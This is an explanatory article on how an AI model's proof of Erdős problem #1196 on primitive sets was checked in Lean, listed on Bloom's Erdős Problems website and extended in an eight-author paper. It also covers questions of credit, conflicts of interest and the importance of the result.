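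This statement leaves out the rate in the model's bound, 1 + O(1/log x). If Gauss proved only the version with o(1), the check covers the original conjecture but not the rate. Alexeev and colleagues attach the formalization to their theorem that includes the rate, which suggests that Gauss proved the stronger bound.

### Erdős #124, where the wording was the problem

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, later one of the eight authors, gave Erdős problem #124 to Aristotle, the AI tool from Harmonic. Within hours, it found a proof and formalized it in Lean. The proof was correct, but it solved the easier of two versions of the problem.

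The problem starts with several whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

The easier version allows the power d^0, which is 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the available powers in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. For any number M on the list, the powers of d that are smaller than M add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over every d gives at least M − 1, so each number on the list is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is then a sum of numbers from the list.

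The harder version forbids the 1s and requires that the starting numbers have no common factor. With 3, 4 and 7, the smallest available power is 3, so this argument fails at the first step.

Erdős stated problem #124 in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, according to an account quoted on Hacker News. Bloom wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős asked in at least one source, but that its solution did not appear to apply to the harder version in the original paper. He considered the easier version comparable to a mathematical competition problem. Lean could not have revealed any of this, because its kernel has no information about what Erdős meant.

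The same risk is small for #1196. Alexeev and colleagues cite four publications, from 1970 to 2013, as sources for the conjecture and mention no competing version. Lichtman's earlier bound was for the same quantity. The experts who read the model's argument knew which theorem it had to prove and found that it did. So a mistake in the Lean statement would be an error in the formalization and would not reopen the conjecture.

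Such a slip would also be easy to find, because the statement uses only divisibility, logarithms and an infinite sum, all of which are in Mathlib. By contrast, Xena reports that stating the classification of finite simple groups in Lean takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

### The other theorems in the paper

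Alexeev separately used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to formalize #164, the conjecture that the primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set. His code contains two proofs. One uses a von Mangoldt chain modified to stop when it reaches a prime. The other groups the members of a primitive set by their smallest prime factor and shows that those with smallest prime factor p have a total weight of at most 1/(p log p), the weight of p itself. Adding these bounds over all primes shows that the set's Erdős sum is at most that of the primes.

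Lichtman had proved the bound for each odd prime in 2023, but the case p = 2 was new. In that case, no primitive set of even numbers has an Erdős sum above that of {2}, about 0.721. Alexeev and colleagues count this as a separate main theorem, and the Codex code covers it too. Alexeev wrote the formal proofs in terms of flows between numbers instead of random chains. That probably made the proofs easier to formalize, because flows need only sums and inequalities, with no random process to define.

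Between them, Gauss and Codex covered three of the paper's six main theorems by May 2026:

| Main theorem | Lean proof cited in the paper |
|---|---|
| Primitive sets of large numbers have Erdős sums of at most 1 + O(1/log x) (#1196) | Gauss |
| The primes have the largest Erdős sum (#164) | Codex, two proofs |
| Among primitive sets of numbers with at least k prime factors, all from a given set of odd primes, the numbers with exactly k have the largest sum | None |
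| Among primitive sets of even numbers, {2} has the largest sum | Codex |
| A known bound on the sum of 1/n over part of a primitive set, with a new proof | None |
| A sufficiently dense set contains an infinite divisibility chain that is also dense (#1217) | None |

For the other three, readers have to rely on the written proofs and the authors' review. One of the three is #1217. GPT-5.4 Pro first proved two of the main theorems on its own, #1196 and #1217, and the paper cites a Lean proof only for #1196.

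## What does it mean that the website lists the problem as solved?

On Bloom's website, #1196 has the label PROVED (LEAN). This means Bloom and the volunteers who help with the database accept that the conjecture is true, and that a proof has passed a check in Lean. A problem gets the same label when someone finds a forgotten solution in an old journal, so the label doesn't mean the proof is new. Referees don't have to approve a proof before the label changes.

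### How the website works

Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started the list in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems were still open. According to Quanta Magazine, he built it for his own use, with a couple of hundred problems and code by ChatGPT, and put it online so he could reach it from anywhere. He hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from open to solved, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

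Bloom added a comment feature to the site in August 2025, when it had nearly 1,000 problems. The site does not verify comments, so a proof posted in one has no official standing until the problem's label changes.

Bloom wrote on X in October 2025 that the label "open" on Erdős Problems only means he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. By December, the site's open problems came with a disclaimer to the same effect, which asked readers to search the literature themselves before putting significant effort into a solution. Bloom's answer to the FAQ question of whether the database is up to date begins with "No".

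Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, tracks the labels over time. On 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems:

| Label | Meaning | Problems | With a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | The answer is yes | 336 | 183 |
| Disproved | The answer is no | 139 | 97 |
| Solved | Resolved in some other way, for example by finding a size that Erdős asked for | 101 | 33 |
| Open | Unresolved, and no finite computation could settle it | 593 | – |
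| Falsifiable, verifiable or decidable | Unresolved, but a finite computation might settle it | 40 | – |
| Independent, not provable or not disprovable | The standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, or can't settle it in one direction | 12 | – |

Five of the unresolved problems had a Lean solution on record. Willems explains that people can enter a Lean solution before anyone has reviewed it and updated the problem's status.

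Bloom shares control of the labels with other people. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion among people who write Erdős problems in Lean, Huschenbeth (2026) asked which labels count as open. Bloom replied that the site takes the status directly from a wiki, a shared database that Tao set up and that other people can update. Bloom sets the colour by hand, green for solved and red for open. The status and colour usually agree, but they can differ. For example, problem #580 has the status "decidable" but was red, perhaps because the computation that would settle it is far too long to run.

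Bloom added that for many problems it is "somewhat of a matter of taste" when they count as solved. Someone may have proved a statement for all large numbers, leaving a finite but enormous number of cases to check. Other problems can be read in several ways. Problem #741, for example, asks about the density of certain sets, and density has more than one definition. The site marks #741 as solved, although Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent settled two readings of one part and that a third remains open.

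Neither difficulty affects #1196. The conjecture is only about what happens as x grows, so there are no small cases to check, and the model's bound covers every primitive set. The size of the error term is still open, but Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi asked only whether the error tends to zero.

### The record of #1196

The entry for #1196 was probably less than eight months old when Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. Willems's figures imply that the database held 992 problems in September 2025, so the number 1196 was probably not yet in use. A list of seven problems about primitive sets on the site on 7 December 2025 doesn't include #1196 either. So readers had had little time to notice if the problem was wrongly listed as open.

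Price's run was on 13 April 2026, and by 29 April heise online had reported that the site marked the problem as solved. It is unconfirmed whether the label changed before or after the Lean check finished. The database records 22 changes from unresolved to resolved in April.

The last recorded edit to the entry was on 12 May, and on 1 June its label was PROVED (LEAN). In the short entry, Bloom writes that GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem, "prompted by Price", and gives the bound the model proved. He mentions Lichtman's earlier bound, refers readers to the comments for refinements, and cites the eight-author paper for an account of the proof and the method. A line of thanks to Price appears at the bottom.

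The entry doesn't mention Gauss, the system that wrote the Lean proof, or record who checked the argument before the label changed. It does list a user as "working on formalising the results", weeks after Gauss had finished. Users set such notices themselves, so they can easily go out of date.

The website almost certainly still listed the problem as solved in the autumn. According to Willems, no problem in the database lost its resolved status between January and 17 October 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the entry's wording has changed since 1 June.

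### Was there an earlier proof?

A correct proof of an "open" problem may not be the first one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. The model had found the solutions in existing papers, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician, and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, were using it to search the literature. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil took it down after taunts from rivals, including Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

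The searches helped the website because Bloom could cite papers he had not known about. A problem whose solution was found this way should be listed as solved. Weil mistakenly treated "open" as proof that nobody had solved the problem.

Barreto and Price made a similar mistake at Christmas 2025 with #333, a problem about sums of sets of integers. The site still listed it as open 48 years after Erdős had settled it. Barreto then asked the site's members to put more effort into searching the literature on open problems.

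Checking the logic of a proof more carefully would not have prevented either mistake. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but it has no record of who proved the theorem first.

Some problems labeled "open" on the site had forgotten solutions. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported the results of running its Gemini model on 700 problems with that label. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four of them and found old solutions to nine others.

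That ratio is a poor guide to #1196, because specialists had worked on the problem for years. Lichtman's paper proving the record bound of 1.399 had been public since February 2022, and a reader who knew of a proof of the constant 1 would have had good reason to tell him. Lichtman wrote that he had often discussed the problem with James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, and had consulted other experts, including Carl Pomerance, his co-author on the 2018 paper about primitive sets. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular.

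An earlier proof by the same method is even less likely, because Alexeev and colleagues show that the method also gives a short proof of the better-known #164. Mathematicians were looking for a proof of #164 until Lichtman found one in 2022, so anyone who already had the method could have solved that problem too.

Several people who had published on primitive sets or related subjects joined the discussion on the website, and by 1 June nobody there had produced an earlier proof. None of this can rule out an earlier proof completely, but the case for novelty is much stronger than it was for #333, where Barreto had only his own search to rely on.

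#### Older versions of the method

The method's novelty is harder to judge than the theorem's, because a method can resemble earlier work to different degrees. One contributor to the thread asked Gemini to compare the proofs from Arb Research's runs with existing work in probability theory. They reported that Richard Arratia, Andrew Barbour and others had already studied the random numbers that appear in the zeta process, one moment at a time. The trick of replacing the steps of a chain with random clocks apparently goes back to a 1968 paper by Krishna Athreya and Samuel Karlin. The contributor thought the new part was linking the random numbers at different times into a single divisibility chain.

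The thread also contains an older example of a random process on divisors. An identity named after Olivier Ramaré, which number theorists use to study functions on short intervals, corresponds to the simpler rule of removing one of a number's prime factors at random, with equal chances, which doesn't help with #1196.

Mathematicians had used random divisors before, but nobody has pointed to an earlier use of the von Mangoldt chain to bound Erdős sums. Alexeev and colleagues write that the literature since Erdős's 1935 paper seems to have overlooked the method. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to known methods, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

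### How the listing differs from peer review

A journal editor sends a paper to referees, who advise on whether it is correct, new, clearly written and interesting enough to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a similar exercise for AI proofs, the second round of a project called First Proof. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. They judged correctness, novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

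The label on Bloom's website doesn't show how readable a proof is or how important the problem is. Either the model's raw output or the polished version could have earned #1196 the label PROVED, because a proof doesn't have to be readable to settle a problem. But the Lean part of the label is a stricter test of correctness than ordinary refereeing, because referees often accept steps that look routine.

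The website was also much faster than journal publication. It listed #1196 as solved within 16 days of Price's run, while the journal version of Lichtman's proof of #164 appeared 16 months after he posted the proof online. Much of that time may have been spent waiting and revising, but mathematicians who read only journals would have learned of the result more than a year late.

The proof was accepted quickly, but with somewhat less independent review. Lichtman and Tao were among the first experts to praise the argument in public, and both became authors of the paper about it, so no journal would let them referee it. Sawin, who was not one of the eight authors, tested the method in detail on the forum, but he did so out of interest, and nobody was assigned to look for mistakes. The Lean check makes up for much of this, since the kernel gives the same result whoever runs it.

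Other problems may not get as much attention as #1196 did. Tao has since stepped away from the Erdős problems community to do other work, according to Quanta Magazine. In October 2026, OpenAI released over 700 proofs at once, according to Epoch AI. That is far more than the people in one forum could discuss as thoroughly as they discussed #1196.

The difference from a journal can matter for money, too. Erdős offered prizes for many of his problems, and the Combinatorics Foundation now pays them. Bloom's FAQ explains that it does so only after a reputable journal has published the solution, so a green label is not enough. (The entry for #1196 lists no prize.)

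If a published paper turns out to be wrong, its authors are responsible, and the journal can correct or retract it. On the website, users are responsible for their own comments, and Bloom is responsible for the colour of the entry. GPT-5.4 Pro can't take responsibility for the proof it wrote, so in practice the eight people who signed the paper are responsible for it.

Mistakes are easier to correct on the website than in a journal. Anyone can report one in a comment or by email, and Bloom or another contributor can then change the problem's status in minutes. Willems counts six cases in the last three months of 2025 in which a problem lost its resolved status, compared with 52 in which an existing problem gained it.

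## What did the eight-author paper add, and who gets the credit?

On 4 May 2026, three weeks after Price's run, eight people posted a paper that turned the model's argument into a general method. They used random divisibility chains to prove six main theorems. Four were new, and the other two already had longer proofs. The authors, in alphabetical order, are Boris Alexeev (OpenAI), Kevin Barreto (Cambridge), Yanyang Li (Southeast University, Nanjing), Jared Duker Lichtman (Stanford), Liam Price (no institution listed), Jibran Iqbal Shah (University of Toronto), Quanyu Tang (Xi'an Jiaotong University), and Terence Tao.

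### The six theorems

The paper ends with a disclosure of how the authors used AI:

| Theorem | New or known | What AI did | What people did for the initial proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive sets of large numbers (#1196) | New | GPT-5.4 Pro found the initial proof on its own | Nothing listed |
| The primes have the largest Erdős sum (#164) | Known since 2022 | GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the initial proof | Supplied the random chain and suggested two lemmas |
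| Numbers with at least k prime factors, all odd | New | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped with the initial proof, and ChatGPT did numerical work for one lemma | Not itemized |
| Primitive sets of even numbers | New | GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the proof | Not itemized |
| Sums of 1/n over primitive sets | Known since 2004 | Nothing listed | Not itemized |
| Long divisibility chains (#1217) | New | GPT-5.4 Pro found the initial proof on its own | Nothing listed |

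The authors also used ChatGPT to search the literature, proofread the paper and write code for figures. Five of the paper's remarks developed from comments by GPT, and the authors discarded several others. One covers primitive sets of large numbers that share no factor with a fixed number. For example, the Erdős sum of a primitive set of large odd numbers is at most about 1/2 instead of 1.

Most of the theorems need their own version of the chain. The von Mangoldt chain doesn't suit #164 because it can skip the primes. From 8, it moves to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each. Alexeev and colleagues redirect the move to 1 so that it goes to 2, which raises the probability of reaching 2 in one step to 2/3. They then run the process in reverse, starting with a mass of 1/(p log p) on each prime p and moving it up through multiples. Exactly 1/(n log n) passes through every n above 1. Each upward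 path contains at most one member of a primitive set, so the set's Erdős sum is at most the total starting mass, which is the Erdős sum of the primes.

This takes about two pages, plus some estimates that the other proofs share. Lichtman's paper with the first proof of #164 is 21 pages long, although it contains other results.

The theorem about odd prime factors repairs the conjecture of Banks and Martin from 2013. They expected that, among primitive sets of numbers with at least k prime factors, the numbers with exactly k would have the largest Erdős sum. This fails if the prime 2 is allowed. The numbers with exactly ten prime factors have a sum of 0.9971, which is more than the 0.9888 for exactly six. The new theorem shows that the conjecture is true when all the primes come from a fixed set of odd primes. (In Tao's blog post, the condition is "at most k" prime factors instead of "at least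 k". That is a slip, since the odd primes would be a counterexample for k = 2.)

For this theorem, the chain has to stop at the numbers with exactly k prime factors and must not jump over them, so it removes one prime at a time. It removes p with probability proportional to

a · log p · p/(p − 2),

where a is the exponent of p. From 45 = 3² · 5, it removes a 3 with probability 0.71 and the 5 with probability 0.29. The extra factor p/(p − 2) favours small primes. It is 3 for p = 3 and close to 1 for large primes, but for p = 2 it would mean dividing by zero, so this chain works only for odd numbers.

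The theorem about even numbers needs less adjustment. Every even number is 2n for some n, and its weight is half of 1/(n log 2n). The ordinary von Mangoldt chain is compatible with this weight too. Running the chain upwards from 1 shows that no primitive set of even numbers has a larger Erdős sum than {2}.

The result on sums of 1/n goes back to Rudolf Ahlswede, Levon Khachatrian and Sárközy. The sum of 1/n over all whole numbers between y/x and y is about log x. The members of a primitive set in that range contribute at most a constant times log x/√(log log x), a share that tends to zero as x grows. For this result, Alexeev and colleagues replaced the von Mangoldt chain with one that starts at numbers with no prime factor below x and multiplies them by random powers of small primes. The powers can come in any order, so the chain can reach each n by many routes, and it hits n often enough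 to give the bound.

### How #1217 reuses the method

Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi also made a conjecture in 1966 about sets that are far from primitive. The Erdős sum of all whole numbers from 2 to x is about log log x. The conjecture says that if a set A has a share Δ of this total for arbitrarily large x, then A contains an infinite divisibility chain with about Δ log log x members up to x, again for arbitrarily large x.

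This is easy for some sets. The even numbers have Δ = 1/2, and the powers of 2 form a chain with about log x/log 2 members up to x, far more than needed. A harder example is the set of numbers n with within 1 percent of log log n prime factors. Hardy and Ramanujan proved that almost all whole numbers are in this set, so Δ = 1. Each step up a divisibility chain adds at least one prime factor, so a chain in this set has at most about 1.01 log log x members up to x. If the conjecture is true, the set must therefore contain a chain that is nearly as long as possible.

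A finite version follows directly from the proof of #1196. If no divisibility chain in a set of large numbers has more than h members, the set's Erdős sum is at most about h, so a set of large numbers with an Erdős sum of 10 must contain a chain with about ten members. But this argument may produce a different chain for each x, and Alexeev and colleagues see no obvious way to join these chains into one infinite chain.

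They avoid this problem by using the upward chain from the forum discussion, which starts at 1 and passes through each n with probability ν(n), which is close to 1/(n log n). Each run produces an infinite divisibility chain. Summing ν(n) over the members of A up to x shows that, for suitable x, a run includes about Δ log log x of them on average.

That average could still be misleading. Suppose that at each scale xⱼ in a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, …, a run met the set j² log log xⱼ times with probability 1/j², and otherwise not at all. The average would be log log xⱼ at every scale. But the probabilities 1/j² have a finite sum, so almost every run would meet the set at only finitely many scales.

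The authors rule this out by bounding the average of the *square* of the number of meetings. In the imaginary example, the average square would be j² times (log log x)², and j² grows without limit. In the actual chain, it is at most a constant times (log log x)². The square is essentially a count of pairs m ≤ n that the same run passes through. On its way from 1 to n, a run visits at most as many numbers as n has prime factors, and typical numbers up to x have only about log log x prime factors.

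Given this bound, the reverse Fatou lemma, a standard result, shows that a run has a positive probability of meeting A often enough at infinitely many scales, so at least one chain does what the conjecture requires. The probabilities that gave an upper bound for primitive sets are used here to give a lower bound on the length of a chain.

The solution posted under #1217 on Bloom's website used a variant of the random clocks that the model had also built in several of Arb's runs on #1196. According to a post in the #1196 thread, that variant no longer skips numbers, but its probabilities are messier.

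### Chojecki's result on #858

Przemek Chojecki, who was outside the group of eight, used the method to solve Problem #858. He had posted the solution by 24 April, at most eleven days after Price's run. Bloom credits it to "Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro" in *Erdős Problem #858*.

The problem concerns sets of whole numbers up to N that satisfy a weaker condition than primitivity. If one number a in the set divides another, b, then b/a must have a prime factor no larger than a. So a set may contain 3 and 6, because 6/3 = 2, but not 2 and 6, because 6/2 = 3. The question is how large the sum of 1/n over such a set can be, as a share of log N.

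The set of all integers from √N to N satisfies the condition, since b/a is then at most √N, which is at most a. Their reciprocals add up to about half of log N. Chojecki showed that the best possible share of log N tends to 0.6187…. For primitive sets, the best share tends to zero.

A summary in the thread explains the proof with flows. It writes each number n as a product of primes in increasing order, then cuts the product at the last place where the primes before the cut multiply to less than the next prime. All of n's weight, 1/n, flows to the product before the cut. For 42 = 2 · 3 · 7, the cut comes after 2 · 3, because 6 is less than 7, so the weight flows to 6. For 30 = 2 · 3 · 5, the cut comes after 2, because 6 is more than 5, so the weight flows to 2. These moves never lead from one member of an allowed set to another.

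The choice for each n is whether to include n itself or the numbers that send their weight to it. If n = N^u, the numbers np with a single large prime p send it about log((1 − u)/u) times its own weight. At u = 0.28 this is 0.94, and numbers with two extra primes add about 0.06, which brings the total to roughly 1. The break-even point is therefore near N^0.28, and including n is better only above that point. The best set consists of the numbers above the break-even point whose next move takes them below it.

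This proof went through less checking than the one for #1196. The first write-up came out of a long back-and-forth with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro, and another user thought the write-ups were rushed. The AI tool Aristotle translated the chain argument into Lean but left eight gaps, which Chojecki reduced to two. The user who had thought the write-ups were rushed accepted one of these as a standard theorem but wanted a proof of the other. On 9 June the problem had the label SOLVED, without "Lean" added. Chojecki had also posted a solution to #856 using much the same method.

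### Generation, verification and digestion

Tao uses #1196 to illustrate the difference between generating, verifying and digesting a proof. Digesting, in his sense, means explaining a verified proof and connecting it with earlier work and later uses. In his blog post, Tao describes the first two steps as "extremely rapid due to modern AI tools" and digestion as slower work that needs expert attention.

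The dates support his account. Generating the proof took 80 minutes, and the LaTeX version took about another half hour. Lichtman endorsed the argument within about two days, and the Lean check finished within 16 days. The paper appeared on day 21, when its authors still called it a work in progress that they had released early because of public interest. They planned to look for more applications and formalize more of the theorems before submitting it to a journal. It is unconfirmed whether they have since posted a revised version or submitted the paper, or whether a journal has accepted it.

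Three weeks is still quick for a paper with six theorems, and AI helped with this stage too. Tao writes that the AI's role in the results ranged from "completely autonomous AI queries to traditional pen-and-paper calculations". Verifying and digesting also partly overlapped, since anyone who rederived the theorem on the forum was both testing and explaining it. The distinction is useful mainly because, if everyone had stopped after the Lean check, the conjecture would have been settled but other mathematicians would not have had the link to the Mertens chain or the short proof of #164.

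### Whose name goes on the proof?

On the website, Bloom credits #1196 to "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)". The paper has eight human authors and mentions the model only in the text. These choices are compatible because Bloom recorded where the first proof came from, while the eight authors took responsibility for correcting any errors in a paper that also contains five other theorems.

Still, the author list doesn't reliably show who contributed what. Price wrote the prompt and, by his own account, can't verify the proof. Will Sawin found a formula for the exactly invariant weight, and George Lowther proved that such a weight exists, but neither is an author, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone invited them. The names are in alphabetical order, as is normal in mathematics, so the order doesn't show how much each person contributed. The disclosure separates human work from AI work for some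 theorems, but includes little about which person did what.

Credit was divided differently for Erdős problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents the solution that Barreto had obtained in January. Sothanaphan is the only author, but credits the result in the abstract to GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, "operated by Kevin Barreto". According to Quanta Magazine, Sothanaphan had ChatGPT write the paper.

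*Short proofs in combinatorics, probability and number theory II* (2026) answers five of Erdős's questions and states in its abstract that "each proof is due to an internal model at OpenAI". In *A negative answer to Erdős Problem #786* (2026), the sole author acknowledges that GPT models and Anthropic's Claude helped develop the proofs and the Lean code, and takes "full responsibility for the content".

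OpenAI has gone further and listed itself as the author of papers. Its May 2026 paper on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart, lists only "OpenAI" as author. Other mathematicians now cite such papers the same way. *Coprime pairs with equal sum of divisors, assuming smooth shifted primes* (2026) cites a September preprint by OpenAI with no individual author.

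A company credited with a paper can correct it, but the company's name doesn't tell readers which employees chose the problem, discarded failed attempts or rewrote the argument. Naming a model shows where the idea came from, but the model can't take responsibility for a mistake. The eight-author paper has people who can, and it links to the original chat for #1196. The link makes its account of the AI's role unusually easy to check, at least for that theorem.

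Wouter van Doorn, the forum contributor who rewrites ChatGPT's proofs, told Quanta Magazine that "a lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI".

If the goal of mathematics is understanding, as Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University argues, the people who connected the model's proof to the earlier literature deserve a large share of the credit for #1196. The model deserves some too, because its choice of chain is a large part of what people now understand better, and because the random clocks, which give the invariant weight its simplest interpretation, first appeared in Arb's runs of GPT-5.4 Pro.

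### Ties to OpenAI and Math, Inc.

Soon after the announcement, critics online objected that Lichtman and Tao, who had both praised the result, were connected to Math, Inc., the start-up whose system Gauss formalized the proof. One suggested that an ethics commission should investigate.

Alexeev has a clear tie to OpenAI, which he gives as his address in the paper. Barreto lists his Cambridge college, but he said in April that he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder. Lichtman lists Stanford, but he had helped Math, Inc. present its earlier work. His exact position at the company is unconfirmed. For Tao, the critics pointed to a fellowship programme and a published conversation on the company's website, neither of which shows that he has a financial interest. In the paper, he lists support from an endowed chair, a research fund and the US National Science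 Foundation.

The acknowledgments describe the use of AI in detail but don't discuss these ties. A sentence or two about them would have helped, because OpenAI benefits from a story about its model solving a famous problem, and Math, Inc. benefits from having checked the solution.

The ties matter little for whether the theorem is true, since anyone can read the proof or run the Lean code, but they matter more for the account of who did what. Price's chat is public, but for most of the other theorems, readers have to trust the authors' description of the AI's role. On #164 at least, that description does little to promote OpenAI, because the authors credit people with the main ideas.

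Judgements of beauty and importance, such as Lichtman's praise of the proof as a "Book Proof", depend most on who makes them. Lichtman's link to an AI company gave him a reason to be generous, but he had also worked on the problem for seven years and may not have enjoyed being beaten to the result. According to Lichtman, Bloom asked whether this was "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI". Bloom had publicly rebuked an OpenAI vice-president for exaggerating just six months earlier, so he seems unlikely to have been flattering the company.

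### How important is it?

A Book proof is short and elegant, but not necessarily important. Lichtman also said that the proof looks strikingly compact in hindsight, but that the construction is quite special among many similar ones. Arb's runs cast some doubt on how special it is, because the model apparently reached the bound several times without highlighting the von Mangoldt chain.

Tao's public comments were more guarded than "Book Proof" might suggest. In late April, he told Scientific American that "we have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy". He called this a nice achievement and added, "I think the jury is still out on the long-term significance." Experts had accepted the argument by then, so he was not questioning its correctness.

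Lichtman was more hopeful because he had felt since graduate school that the problems about primitive sets had something in common. The paper supports this view by using closely related chains to prove theorems that had previously needed separate arguments.

On 20 May, five weeks after the proof of #1196, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In a companion paper, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the work to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that," he added. That comparison includes #1196. Quanta Magazine called the unit distance result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, but described #1196 as one of Price and Barreto's more significant results.

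Physics World reasonably suggests judging a new mathematical framework by whether it turns up naturally in various branches of mathematics and whether other people build it into their own work. The von Mangoldt chain and its relatives have made a decent start. Within two months of Price's run, people had used them on #164, #1217, #858 and #856, and had extended the method to polynomials and permutations. But nearly all of these uses are close to the original problem, and most came from people who were already following the discussion.

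The paper also names a neighbouring problem, #143, that its authors couldn't solve this way. It replaces whole numbers with real numbers, and the question is whether the Erdős sum stays finite when no whole-number multiple of one member comes within 1 of another. A random process has no divisibility chain to follow here, because real numbers that only nearly divide each other don't line up in chains. For example, 2.4 nearly divides 5, and 5 nearly divides 10.8, but 2.4 does not nearly divide 10.8, because its closest multiples, 9.6 and 12, are both 1.2 away.
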